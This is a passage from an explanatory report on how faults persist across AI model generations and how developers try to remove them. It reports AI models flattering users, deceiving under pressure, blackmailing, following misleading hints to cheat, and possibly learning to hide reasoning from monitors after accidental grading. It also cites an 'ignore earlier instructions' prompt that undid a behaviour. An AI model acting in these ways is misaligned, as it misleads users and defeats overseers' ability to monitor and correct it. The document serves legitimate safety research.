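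OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference in their scores. Scores for monitorability, which is how much a reader can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and got the same result, which makes this one of the few cases here with a proper comparison. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the measured properties of the reasoning did not change substantially.

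Redwood's main objection concerns scale. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, and the comparison of graders could have missed a disagreement in 1% of cases. Redwood guesses that the whole run may have involved ten trillion tokens. The training that the reasoning could have influenced unnoticed is then up to

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens.

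Even this small fraction may exceed all the reinforcement learning in most published experiments on the subject. OpenAI knows the true figure but treats it as commercially sensitive.

A rare effect could also escape every test. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and a grader that penalizes it only in those cases. The model would learn to stop mentioning the desire, but its other reasoning and its monitorability score would stay the same. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood puts the chance that the fault made the models hide something of this kind at perhaps 3%, and says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern Redwood would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

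### Whether later models could inherit the effect

Even if a developer repairs the code, the affected model's writing may already be in the training data for its successors. In both reviews, Redwood Research says later models could learn to leave things out of their reasoning by imitating models that had learned to. Redwood notes that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, and is moderately concerned that this will make faults in general hard to fix.

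Anthropic describes such a chain in a footnote. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models. Those models had learned in a similar way from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic says this is the main indirect pressure on Mythos Preview's reasoning that it knows of. The incentive may therefore still have some influence several generations after Anthropic stopped applying it.

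This possibility makes the comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 hard to interpret. The exposed share fell from 7.8% to 0.1%, but one reader of Redwood's post pointed out that results on the tests of stealth and monitorability barely changed. That could mean the exposure had little effect, or that it did harm that Opus 4.8 inherited from transcripts. A fair comparison would need a successor trained on transcripts from before the fault.

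Nobody has shown that such inheritance happened. Distillation experiments make it plausible, because the student imitates the teacher's written reasoning, and a filter cannot detect what the teacher leaves out. To remove a reluctance to mention cheating, a developer would have to notice that sentences were missing.

The accidental grading may also be a minor cause. Redwood points out that rewards for good-looking answers can affect the reasoning too, even when no grader sees it. One commenter on the review added that fine-tuning on tidy reasoning might teach a model that its reasoning should look tidy, even if the source was not concealing anything. Both pressures would remain after the faulty code was removed.

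### Two changes that developers reversed

Some inherited or new faults have gone away quickly and completely. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI adjusted the system prompt two days later and began to restore the previous version the day after that. It later attributed the problem to a combination of changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check.

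How hard each trait was to remove depended more on how much OpenAI had built on it than on how strong it was. OpenAI could remove the flattery without further training by restoring the old weights, which it still had. Users noticed the flattery almost at once, and the few days before the rollback left little time to build anything on the new version. A single goblin, however, could seem charming. By the time OpenAI understood the problem, there was no single earlier version to restore, because the reward, the fine-tuning data and a successor already in training all carried the habit.

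Even after the earlier weights were restored, conversations and ratings from those few days could still enter a later model's training if nobody set them aside. The rollback undid the change that the update had made, but a rollback can do no more than that, and the restored version still showed some flattery.

The second case concerns the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 from scratch but reused GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that some of these tokens made GPT-3 behave strangely. For instance, when they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it returned "distribute".

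The token was the name of a Reddit user who took part in a forum where people count upwards together. Such names were probably common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary but very rare in the text it used to train the models, so the model had an entry for the token but hardly any chance to learn what it meant.

The fault passed from one model to the next through a reused tokenizer, without any copied weights. It ended for these tokens when OpenAI adopted a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The new tokenizer splits the user's name into several ordinary tokens, so no neglected entry is left. This removed the fault rather than suppressing it, because no prompt can trigger a token that is no longer in the vocabulary.

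Developers can easily replace a tokenizer when a new model starts from random weights, but it is much harder when they copy the tables that turn tokens into numbers from an existing model, as Upstage did for Solar Open 2. Replacing the tokenizer also did not fix the process that had caused the fault. Researchers later found poorly trained tokens in many other models, including some that used OpenAI's new vocabulary. These tokens still occur because developers build vocabularies from text that differs from the training data.

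### Why known cases are a poor sample

These cases cannot show how often traits persist, because people are more likely to notice traits that do. Suppose 100 odd habits appear in released models. Ninety last for one generation and ten last for five, and people have a 20% chance of noticing each habit in each generation that has it. They will notice about 18 of the short-lived habits and about seven of the lasting ones, since the chance of noticing a habit at least once in five generations is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Lasting habits would be 27% of the known cases but only 10% of all habits.

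Faults that developers catch during training are even less likely to become known. According to Webull, Anthropic reported that a training data error taught Mythos 5 some bad behaviours it was only supposed to learn to flag, and that the company fixed this before training ended. Outsiders know about it only because Anthropic disclosed it. Companies also decide which measurements to publish. Redwood Research found OpenAI's post convincing if it assumed that the undisclosed facts favour OpenAI, but not at all convincing if it assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure readers.

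Successive releases also differ in too many ways for a simple comparison. Anthropic saw more reasoning about what a grader might want during the training of Opus 4.8 than it had with earlier models, and still more with Mythos 5. This increase could come from reinforcement within a lineage. It could also occur without any inheritance, because more capable models might be better at guessing that a grader exists.

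Developers' explanations of causes are hard to check for the same reason. Anthropic believes that blackmail in Claude models comes from pretraining, and that post-training did not reduce it enough. The teacher-swapping experiments with Gemini pointed to the answers used in fine-tuning. Both explanations could be true of their own models, but only Google DeepMind's is supported by a published experiment in which changing the suspected cause changed the behaviour.

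Similarity between generations can also be reassuring. Anthropic argues that because its earlier models showed no sign of pursuing harmful goals of their own, a new model made by a similar process probably won't either. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the model was so much more capable than its predecessor. Another weakness is that a fault present in every generation would not stand out in a comparison between them.

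### DeepSeek-R1's signature in later models

Outsiders can avoid some of these problems when the weights are public. DeepSeek released small models trained on answers from its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and other groups trained many of these further. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the descendants still wrote like R1.

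Their method ignores what a text is about. It replaces every word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and counts the sequences of three to five that result. The average counts over many answers give each possible teacher a profile. For answer i, let δ_i be the distance between the tested model's pattern and a candidate's profile. The score is

Z = average of (δ_i − μ_i) / σ,

where μ_i is how far the other candidates are from that profile on the same prompt, on average, and σ is how much such distances vary. The candidate with the lowest score is the suspected teacher.

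The correction matters because some models write much like other models. Suppose a tested model is at a distance of 0.50 from R1 and 0.45 from a candidate with a more generic style. If other models are typically 0.60 from R1 and 0.44 from the generic candidate, and σ is 0.05 for both, the scores are −2.0 and +0.2. R1 is the better match because its score is lower, even though the generic candidate is closer.

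Jang and colleagues tested twelve public descendants of two such models, which have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used four sets of prompts, two about mathematics and two of ordinary conversation. On every set, the method picked R1 out of ten candidates for all twelve descendants. It did not pick R1 for either of the two Qwen models that DeepSeek had started from. This kind of comparison, which the companies' cases mostly lack, makes it unlikely that the signature was there before the training on R1's answers.

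Two of the twelve had seen more of R1's answers during their later training, so they provide little evidence about persistence. The other ten had trained by reinforcement learning or by playing games against themselves, with no new text from R1, so their signature must have survived in the weights.

It did not clearly fade, either. On one set of mathematics prompts, seven of the twelve descendants stood out more strongly as R1's students than their parent model did, and on the other set three did. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. If all of those answers have R1's sentence patterns, rewarding the correct ones does not push the model toward a different style.

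Jang and colleagues found the same persistence in thirteen other series of public checkpoints, with five teachers. In each series, the signature appeared during training on a teacher's answers and remained at every later checkpoint. Readers would often miss the signature. When the team asked two language models to name the source of the twelve descendants' answers, the models succeeded for at least eleven descendants on mathematics but for at most one on ordinary conversation.

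A preference for certain sentence patterns is harmless, and nothing in later training penalised it. Traits that affect a model's score could disappear much faster. The method also works only if the true teacher is among the candidates, and it becomes much less accurate when the candidates include models closely related to the teacher.

Jang and colleagues found that further supervised fine-tuning can make the original teacher impossible to identify with any of the methods they tried. The signature may still be present in a weaker form, however, and they warn that a negative result does not prove that a model never learned from a given teacher.

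## Experiments on removing an adopted behaviour

When an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI could withdraw it within days because it still had the old weights. A developer without that option has to change the model, its data or its training. These methods differ mainly in how much earlier work they discard.

| Method | What the developer discards | Main cost | How the trait can still reach later models |
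|---|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | Nothing | A few more words in every prompt | All four routes |
| Further fine-tuning | Nothing | Hundreds or thousands of new examples | All four routes, though the new weights and outputs carry less of the trait |
| Unlearning | One behaviour, if it works as intended | Similar to fine-tuning, with more risk to other abilities | Same as fine-tuning |
| Earlier checkpoint | All training since that checkpoint | Repeating the useful part of that training | Teachers, saved text, recipe |
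| New dataset or teacher | The old answers and the weights trained on them | New answers and another round of fine-tuning | Weights from earlier stages, rewards in the recipe |
| Training from scratch | All the weights | The whole training run | Teachers, saved text, recipe |

The first three methods leave old training text and reward code unchanged. Even training a new model from scratch only prevents it from inheriting the behaviour through copied weights.

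### Adding an instruction

An instruction in the prompt does not change a model's weights, and another instruction may cancel it. In a *DUET* (2026) test, placing a text before each prompt cut a model's score on 500 questions about Harry Potter from about 40 to 4.5. Adding an instruction to ignore earlier instructions brought the score back up to 37.6. A copy trained to behave as if the text were always present kept its low score when given the same added instruction. The training was therefore harder to cancel than the prompt, but a test that uses only prompts does not establish that the knowledge has left the weights.

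Instructions can also fail to fully remove a behaviour when nobody tries to cancel them. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) studied two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. When their system prompt told them to please the user, the models affirmed a false belief on 50% and 67% of test questions. With a defence that changed only the prompt, one model still deceived on 7.6% of questions and the other on 18.3%.

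Some developers instead use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour in the data as acceptable or expected. This is meant to stop the model from learning to behave that way by default. Anthropic has used it in reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on data that leads GPT-4.1 to identify as Adolf Hitler when a question asks for a certain answer format. Without inoculation, the trained models did so in 31% of answers. The team then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that instruction, seven of the ten identified as Hitler in at most 1% of answers.

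The nine models in which inoculation had worked gave the name almost every time when the instruction was restored. Some also gave it when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. The method had made the behaviour depend on a cue that was broader than the exact words used in training.

### Further fine-tuning

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of repair methods. The researchers first trained two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to follow misleading hints, using 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four-fifths of the questions included a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that an expert had chosen it, and the example responses followed the hint. The researchers measured the behaviour by the exploit rate, which is the share of questions on which a model switched to the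 wrong answer when given the hint, counting only questions it answered correctly without one.

The team then tried to suppress the habit with 1,000 new questions that also had misleading hints:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** used example responses that reasoned properly and gave the true answer.
- **Reinforcement learning** rewarded the true answer and penalised the planted one.
- **PEARL**, the team's own method, added a harder exercise to the reinforcement learning. It gave the model the opening of a recorded bad response and rewarded it for recovering and finishing correctly.

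Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model only on responses it begins itself, so once the model rarely starts to cheat, it gets little practice at stopping partway through. PEARL provides that practice.

The team trained the repaired models further to see whether the repairs lasted. One test used 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples, and another used 2,000 examples of the original bad habit. The table gives the exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three training runs. The rate was 26.1% before the team planted the habit and 70.3% afterwards.

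| Repair | Right after the repair | After ordinary reasoning data | After examples of the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Ordinary training roughly doubled the exploit rate, although it included no examples of cheating. The absolute change was small. For supervised fine-tuning, it was from about seven questions per run to about twelve, and every rate in that column remained well below the untouched model's 26.1%. The repairs had made the models less likely to follow hints than they were before anyone planted the habit, and ordinary training reversed part of that extra reduction.

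The last column, which looks worse, also needs a comparison. Training on 2,000 examples originally raised the rate by 44 percentage points. After the repair by supervised fine-tuning, training on another 2,000 raised it by 30. On this rough evidence, the repaired model did not relearn the habit faster than the original model learned it, although the two rounds of training may have differed in other ways.

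Reinforcement learning alone failed on the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, leaving the exploit rate at 74.8% and cutting accuracy on questions without hints from 46.8% to 25.1%. This was probably because nearly every attempt followed the hint, so all the attempts in a group earned the same reward and none had an advantage. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand prevented the failure. Training on the 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples then lowered even the failed model's exploit rate to 5.2%. This training evidently discourages hint-following in Qwen3-4B, so the model's low exploit rates afterwards are weak evidence about which repair lasts.

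He and colleagues also tried to repair a habit with no identifiable trigger. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code had made it give harmful answers to 29.5% of open-ended test prompts. There was no hint to train against, so the team used 500 general safety examples. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate to 3.8%, but it rose to 14.8% after training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. PEARL lowered the rate to 1.0%, and it stayed below 2% throughout the further training. Further training on ordinary reasoning data barely changed the rate for any method. The same model supplied PEARL's rewards and the final scores, which could bias the results in PEARL's favour, so the team ran extra checks with other judges.

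### Repairs that hold only under familiar prompts

A behaviour that rarely appears on standard questions can still appear in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, after which it gave almost no malicious answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, as in the coding data, 0.41% of its answers were malicious, or about ten in 2,400, while the original model gave none.

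The repair removed nearly all of the misbehaviour, even with the cue. Mixing good and bad data in a single round of training worked much worse. With 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% with the coding prompt. Raising the share of insecure code to 90% increased the rate with the coding prompt only to 25.0%.

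The cue can be a topic as well as a format. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no harmful answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

A developer who repairs a model should test it on prompts that resemble the faulty data, which requires knowing what that data looked like. The next model in the lineage may also train on conversations about fishing or code in which the old behaviour still appears.

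### Unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to take one thing out of a model while leaving the rest alone. It needs a forget set, which shows what the model should lose, and a retain set, which shows what it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, minimises

L_retain − L_forget,

where each L is the model's prediction error on one of the sets. Training then makes the model worse at predicting the forget set and better at predicting the retain set.

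Gradient ascent did badly in the tests with misleading hints. GPT-OSS-20B still had an exploit rate of 44.7% afterwards. Qwen3-4B almost never chose the planted answer any more, but it got only 0.7% of the hinted questions right. Gradient ascent penalises the old answer without specifying a new one, so the model can switch to another wrong answer or to nonsense.

Tang and Khanna asked each model each question twice, once neutrally and once with a system prompt that told it to agree with a mistaken user. (A smaller set of questions used other kinds of pressure.) They kept the cases in which the model answered correctly the first time and falsely the second, then used its neutral answer as the target for training it to respond under pressure. The rate of judged deception fell from 50.4% to 2.5% in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and from 66.6% to 0.7% in Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

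The two researchers then tested whether the deception would return. Ten training steps, each on a single example of deception, brought it back on most questions. In QwQ, the rate of deception flagged by an automatic check was 71.1% before unlearning and 1.1% after it. The ten steps raised it to between 65% and 80%, depending on the examples. This worked even when the examples came from questions that were not used in the unlearning. Their improved method, described below, was about as easy to reverse.

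The comparison with the original models comes close to a proper test of removal. The same ten examples made the original QwQ deceive on 44% of the questions on which it had previously been honest, and the original R1 model on 31%. The unlearned models relapsed at higher rates, so the training had suppressed the deception rather than removed it. The comparison is imperfect because the questions on which an original model had been honest may be the ones on which it is hardest to make it deceive.

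Ordinary training did much less damage. After 100 steps, each on one of the model's own honest answers, the flagged rate rose from 1.1% to 2.2% for QwQ and from 4.9% to 5.8% for the R1 model. But developers train on far more than 100 examples between releases.

Tang and Khanna made the repair more durable by simulating such a relapse during unlearning and training the model to recover from it. Ten examples of deception then raised QwQ's flagged rate only to 4.0%. However, each training step took ten times as much computing, and 25 examples were enough to overcome the protection in QwQ.

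### What survives inside a repaired model

Probes of the unlearned models suggest why the deception returned so quickly. The models still represented the pressure to please the user, and unlearning had mainly added an opposing shift in their late layers, which a few steps of further training can cancel.

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, looked for behaviour that had survived fine-tuning in thirteen pairs of models, each an earlier model and a version fine-tuned from it. They gave both models the same prompt, replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the earlier model's, and let its remaining layers finish the answer. The answer should have been nonsense if fine-tuning had made those later layers incompatible with the old activations, and should have shown the new behaviour if the later layers had learned it themselves.

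Usually the answers stayed fluent but resembled those of the earlier model. The share of harmful requests that the safety-trained Llama-2-7B refused fell from 98% to 28%. Adding random noise of the same size left the share at 98%, so disturbance alone does not explain the drop. Three models that had unlearned specialist knowledge also recovered their old scores, in one case while two of the three altered layers were still running.

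The same operation could suppress faults. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 35.6% of general questions. When its clean predecessor supplied the activations at one layer, the rate fell to 5.0%. Its medical advice still scored only 58 out of 100, compared with 82 for the clean model, so some of the medical fault remained. Planted behaviours set off by a trigger phrase were harder to suppress, and disappeared only when the earlier model supplied about 70% or more of the layers.

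These results show that the two models' layers remain compatible, but not that the fine-tuned model still contains the old behaviour. Replacing the activations at layer 20 amounts to running the first 20 layers of the old model and then the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model, so the old model may supply everything that seems to return. Sharma and Trivedi checked this for the unlearned models by using a direction computed from the unlearned model alone. This recovered part of the lost knowledge, so some of it had survived, and the old model had supplied the rest.

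Compatibility between models in a lineage lets a developer who keeps the predecessor's weights test how deep a repair goes, or try replacing a faulty model's layers with clean ones from the predecessor. Sharma and Trivedi leave open whether such a hybrid is fit for release, since they measured only the behaviours they set out to change.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A developer who returns to a checkpoint saved before a fault appeared has no faulty behaviour to suppress, but loses any useful training that came afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, measured this loss in twelve open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code, saved a checkpoint every few steps, and compared each checkpoint's answers with those of the same model trained on secure code.

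Misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In the seven runs that produced significant misalignment, the last checkpoint without it had acquired an average of 93% of the skill that the full run taught, with a range of 75% to 100%. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40 and became misaligned only after that.

A checkpoint counted as clean if its alignment scores showed no statistically significant decline, which is a weaker standard than no decline at all. The team also tested some of these checkpoints with adversarial prompts. The early DeepSeek-V3.1 checkpoint resisted these prompts about as well as the version trained on secure code, but the early Qwen3-235B checkpoint misbehaved about as much as the fully trained one. Qwen3-235B had begun to change before the standard questions detected it, so a developer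 might have to go back further than the first visible signs of misbehaviour.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint works only if the model learns the useful skill and the fault at different times. In these runs, models trained on insecure code learned the skill first. With medical data, the two were harder to separate, and stopping early avoided the resulting untruthfulness in 67% of cases. Rewarding long answers would probably make them even harder to separate, because the model could learn to pad its answers while it learns to answer well.

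A developer who returns to a checkpoint has to change the data, the reward or the length of training, because repeating the old training will reproduce the fault. Schreiber and Goldstein did not have access to GPT-4o's checkpoints, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of its usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

### Replacing a dataset or a teacher

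Replacing the faulty answers and repeating the fine-tuning addresses the source of a trait. Earlier experiments found that this works better than deleting the answers. Epifano also found this advantage in a second base model and when the faulty answers were bad financial advice, but it was smaller for a model trained to exploit its reward. Asking the model that wrote the corrections to pay special attention to safety had no measurable benefit over asking only for correct answers, so the rewriting can be fairly simple.

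The answers used to remove a behaviour must also suit the model being trained, or they can damage its other abilities. When Tang and Khanna trained their two models on correct reference answers without reasoning, the deception went away, but the models learned to skip their reasoning. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 94% to 37% in one model and to 76% in the other. Training on the models' own honest answers, with the reasoning included, left those scores almost unchanged.

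New answers do not help if the trait formed in pretraining or midtraining, or if a reward still in the recipe favours it.

### Starting with new weights

Two models can give the same answers but differ in how easily an old behaviour returns. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed this in a small model (100 million parameters). They trained it on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and treated Korean as the ability to remove. They also trained a second model on English alone, to show what complete removal would look like.

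The English-only model then served as the teacher for two student models, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both trained until their predictions almost exactly matched the teacher's on English and Korean text, so neither student's outputs showed an ability in Korean.

The team next trained all three models on Korean. The student with the old weights relearned it quickly, while the student with random weights learned it at nearly the same speed as the teacher, which had never learned Korean. The results were similar when the team tried to remove multiplication and division instead.

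Training the first student to match the teacher's outputs changed its behaviour but left the underlying capability in its weights. Many settings of the weights give the same outputs, and training stops at one close to where it started. If the student starts with machinery for Korean, the nearest such setting may leave that machinery in place but disconnected. A student that starts from random weights has no such machinery, and nothing in the teacher's outputs would lead it to build any.

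Developers seldom have a perfect teacher, so the team also used one that had been through ordinary unlearning. Its weights still held the suppressed ability, but a student that started from random weights did not acquire it and was much slower to relearn it. In some cases the student resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. Students resisted less well when the unlearning had gone badly, as with one teacher that could still do 6.8% of the forbidden arithmetic and only 62% of the permitted kind.

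Training a student from random weights is expensive. The team therefore tested a compromise called UNDO, which damages the old weights and then repairs them by distillation:

new weight = (1 − α) · old weight + α · β · random number.

For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 0.50 and a random number of 0.20 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. A larger α destroys more of the old model, which makes the removal more robust and the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

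The method worked less well on a released model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. It made specialist knowledge harder to relearn, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by almost five points, and other methods had a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, because they distilled on text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

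A later result from Tang and Khanna fits the same account. Their first method also used distillation, training students on the model's own neutral answers, but the students started from the old weights and the deception returned within ten steps. The student's starting weights therefore seem to matter more than distillation itself.

### Filtering the data before pretraining

The most thorough option is to leave the unwanted material out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and for some models they filtered out documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Another version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed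 from the later part of the data. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on general tests and much worse on questions about the filtered subject. Even after the team trained them on the missing material for 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens, they still knew less about the subject than the ordinary model. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly disabled one such safeguard, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

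A model trained on filtered data can still use information in its prompt. Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues note that when other researchers filtered toxic text from pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suspect that precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without knowing anything in particular. Likewise, when Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI, the model made fewer misaligned choices but still made some.

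Most of the traits in this history are tendencies, such as padding answers. No single set of documents teaches a model to pad, so a developer could retrain a model from scratch and still get one that pads. Removing the reward that favours such a trait is likely to matter more than filtering the training text.

### How distillation can both clean and contaminate

Lee and colleagues used distillation to keep an ability from passing to a new model, whereas distillation passed traits on in the experiments with owls, blackmail and false denials about China. The results are compatible because the experiments differed in several ways.

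The student's training method alone cannot explain the conflict. Lee and colleagues trained all the weights, but Feng and colleagues found that hidden traits can also pass to a student trained this way. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) confirmed this in a small model, Pythia-160M.

Whether a student model picks up its teacher's preference depends more on the starting weights than on the order of the pretraining data. Tang and colleagues compared versions of Pythia-160M that differed in their random initialization, the order of their pretraining data, or both. Each teacher favoured one animal and generated lists of numbers to train the student. A run counted as a success if the student gave that animal a higher probability than every control student did.

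| Student compared with teacher | Successful runs | Median rise in the animal's probability, successful runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Hidden traits can cross between models with different starting weights, but the effect is usually far weaker. The medians understate this contrast because they leave out unsuccessful runs, which were much more common between unlike models. A few runs between unlike models were exceptions, with a rise of up to 61 points even when both the initialization and the text differed. The contrast was smaller in the OLMo family, where the medians were 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points when both differed.

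New weights reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. They don't protect against traits that pass to the student through the teacher's ordinary answers, as blackmail did from Gemma to Nemotron.

The teachers also differed in whether they still expressed the trait. Lee and colleagues suppressed the ability before distillation, so it no longer appeared in the teacher's outputs. The owl-loving and blackmailing teachers still had their traits, which affected what they wrote. Even text that doesn't mention animals can reveal a preference if the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, a teacher that liked bears had bear-related words among its ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as the original model did. Leaving animal names out of the comparison between teacher and student sharply reduced the transfer, though some remained.

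Testing the teacher may not reveal how much bias it will pass on. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference through synthetic documents and varied where in the document the preference appeared. Teachers given documents with the preference at the beginning were about as biased as those given documents with it at the end, but passed on much less of the bias.

An ability such as writing Korean also takes far more information to convey than a preference does. A student model needs thousands of words and rules to write Korean, and it cannot learn them from a teacher that no longer produces Korean text. It needs only a slight shift in what it already knows to prefer bears, and slight hints in the teacher's outputs could supply that shift.

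Lee and colleagues included Korean text in distillation, so their student models learned the teacher's empty predictions for it. This is more like replacing the answers to role-play prompts, which reduced blackmail, than deleting those prompts, which did not reduce it.

To use distillation as a cleaning step, a developer would therefore suppress the trait in the teacher first, start the student from unrelated weights, and include prompts that would normally bring out the trait. Lee and colleagues' evidence that this works is about abilities. To test it directly on a tendency such as padding, researchers could distil a repaired Model A into two students, one with fresh weights and one with Model A's weights, and compare how easily the padding comes back in each.

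### Losing wanted behaviour

These methods can remove good behaviour as well as bad. Sharma and Trivedi eliminated refusals, which the developers wanted, by inserting old activations. Ji and colleagues' elasticity theory predicts that a developer's safety training will be easy to undo because it is a late and fairly small change.

Repairs can also remove good behaviour that nobody thought to measure. Tang and Khanna's first method trained models to answer under pressure exactly as they would without it, and the models learned to ignore much of the system prompt. Before the repair, they kept 27 and 28 of 30 secrets that a prompt asked them to keep, and afterwards they kept two. QwQ's compliance with harmless instructions, such as a request to avoid commas, fell from 94% to 75%. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge did not fall by more than a point, because those tests have no system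 prompt.

Tang and Khanna prevented most of this with two changes. They had the model mention the pressure in its reasoning and decline to give in to it, and they added examples of harmless system prompts that it should follow. Deception stayed at 1.0% and 2.5%, and the models kept 28 and 25 of the 30 secrets. However, the models became less willing to accept a user's correct suggestion when they could not have found the answer themselves.

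*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student that matches its teacher's main score may still have lost abilities that the score does not measure. This matters especially when distillation is used to remove a behaviour, because a student with fresh weights learns only what the teacher's outputs convey. The process that removes suppressed Korean would also remove a rare but useful skill that the distillation prompts never called for.

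Developers can train wanted behaviour to last longer, as Sharma and Trivedi did with refusals. They inserted old activations into Llama 3.1 8B during training and taught it to recover. This training raised the model's refusal rate under that intervention from 54.8% to 95.4%, compared with 60.6% for ordinary refusal training. The model also answered fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous, 77% instead of 88%.

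### Small models and planted traits

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and researchers had introduced the unwanted behaviour themselves. Model size can change the result. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, insecure code caused misalignment in both training runs for only two of the twelve open models, and each of those two had more than 200 billion parameters. Removal may look complete in a small model because the model had less misalignment to begin with.

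A planted trait also usually has one known source, such as a few thousand examples in a single round of fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI's goblins and Gemini's blackmail each had several sources. Traits like these are probably harder to remove from a lineage than the experiments suggest, because a developer can fix one model but miss a source that restores the trait in the next.

Tang and Khanna's study is an exception because its models already had a habit of deceiving users, so the researchers did not have to plant one before training it away. Training suppressed the habit about as well as it suppresses planted traits, and a handful of examples brought it back. The ease of relearning is therefore unlikely to be due only to how researchers plant traits.

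## Whether early adoption decisions deserve extra weight

Most repairs suppress a trait without removing it, so a developer who drops a faulty change may still find its effects in later models. That is a reason to be careful before adopting a change, but waiting for more information also has drawbacks. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve or develop a piece of land when development can't be undone and its future benefits are uncertain. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. They showed that waiting has extra value if it brings information. Economists now call this "option value" or "quasi-option value."

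The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, part of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses a forest as its example. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it for farming later is worth 140 in either case.

Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. An owner who must settle on one of these plans today expects (320 + 60)/2 = 190 from keeping the forest permanently, which beats 140. An owner who can wait for the information will keep the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one, and so expects (320 + 140)/2 = 230. The information is worth 230 − 190 = 40.

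Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If B_keep and B_clear are the future benefits of the two choices and E is the average over possible outcomes, the option value is

E[max(B_keep, B_clear)] − max(E[B_keep], E[B_clear]).

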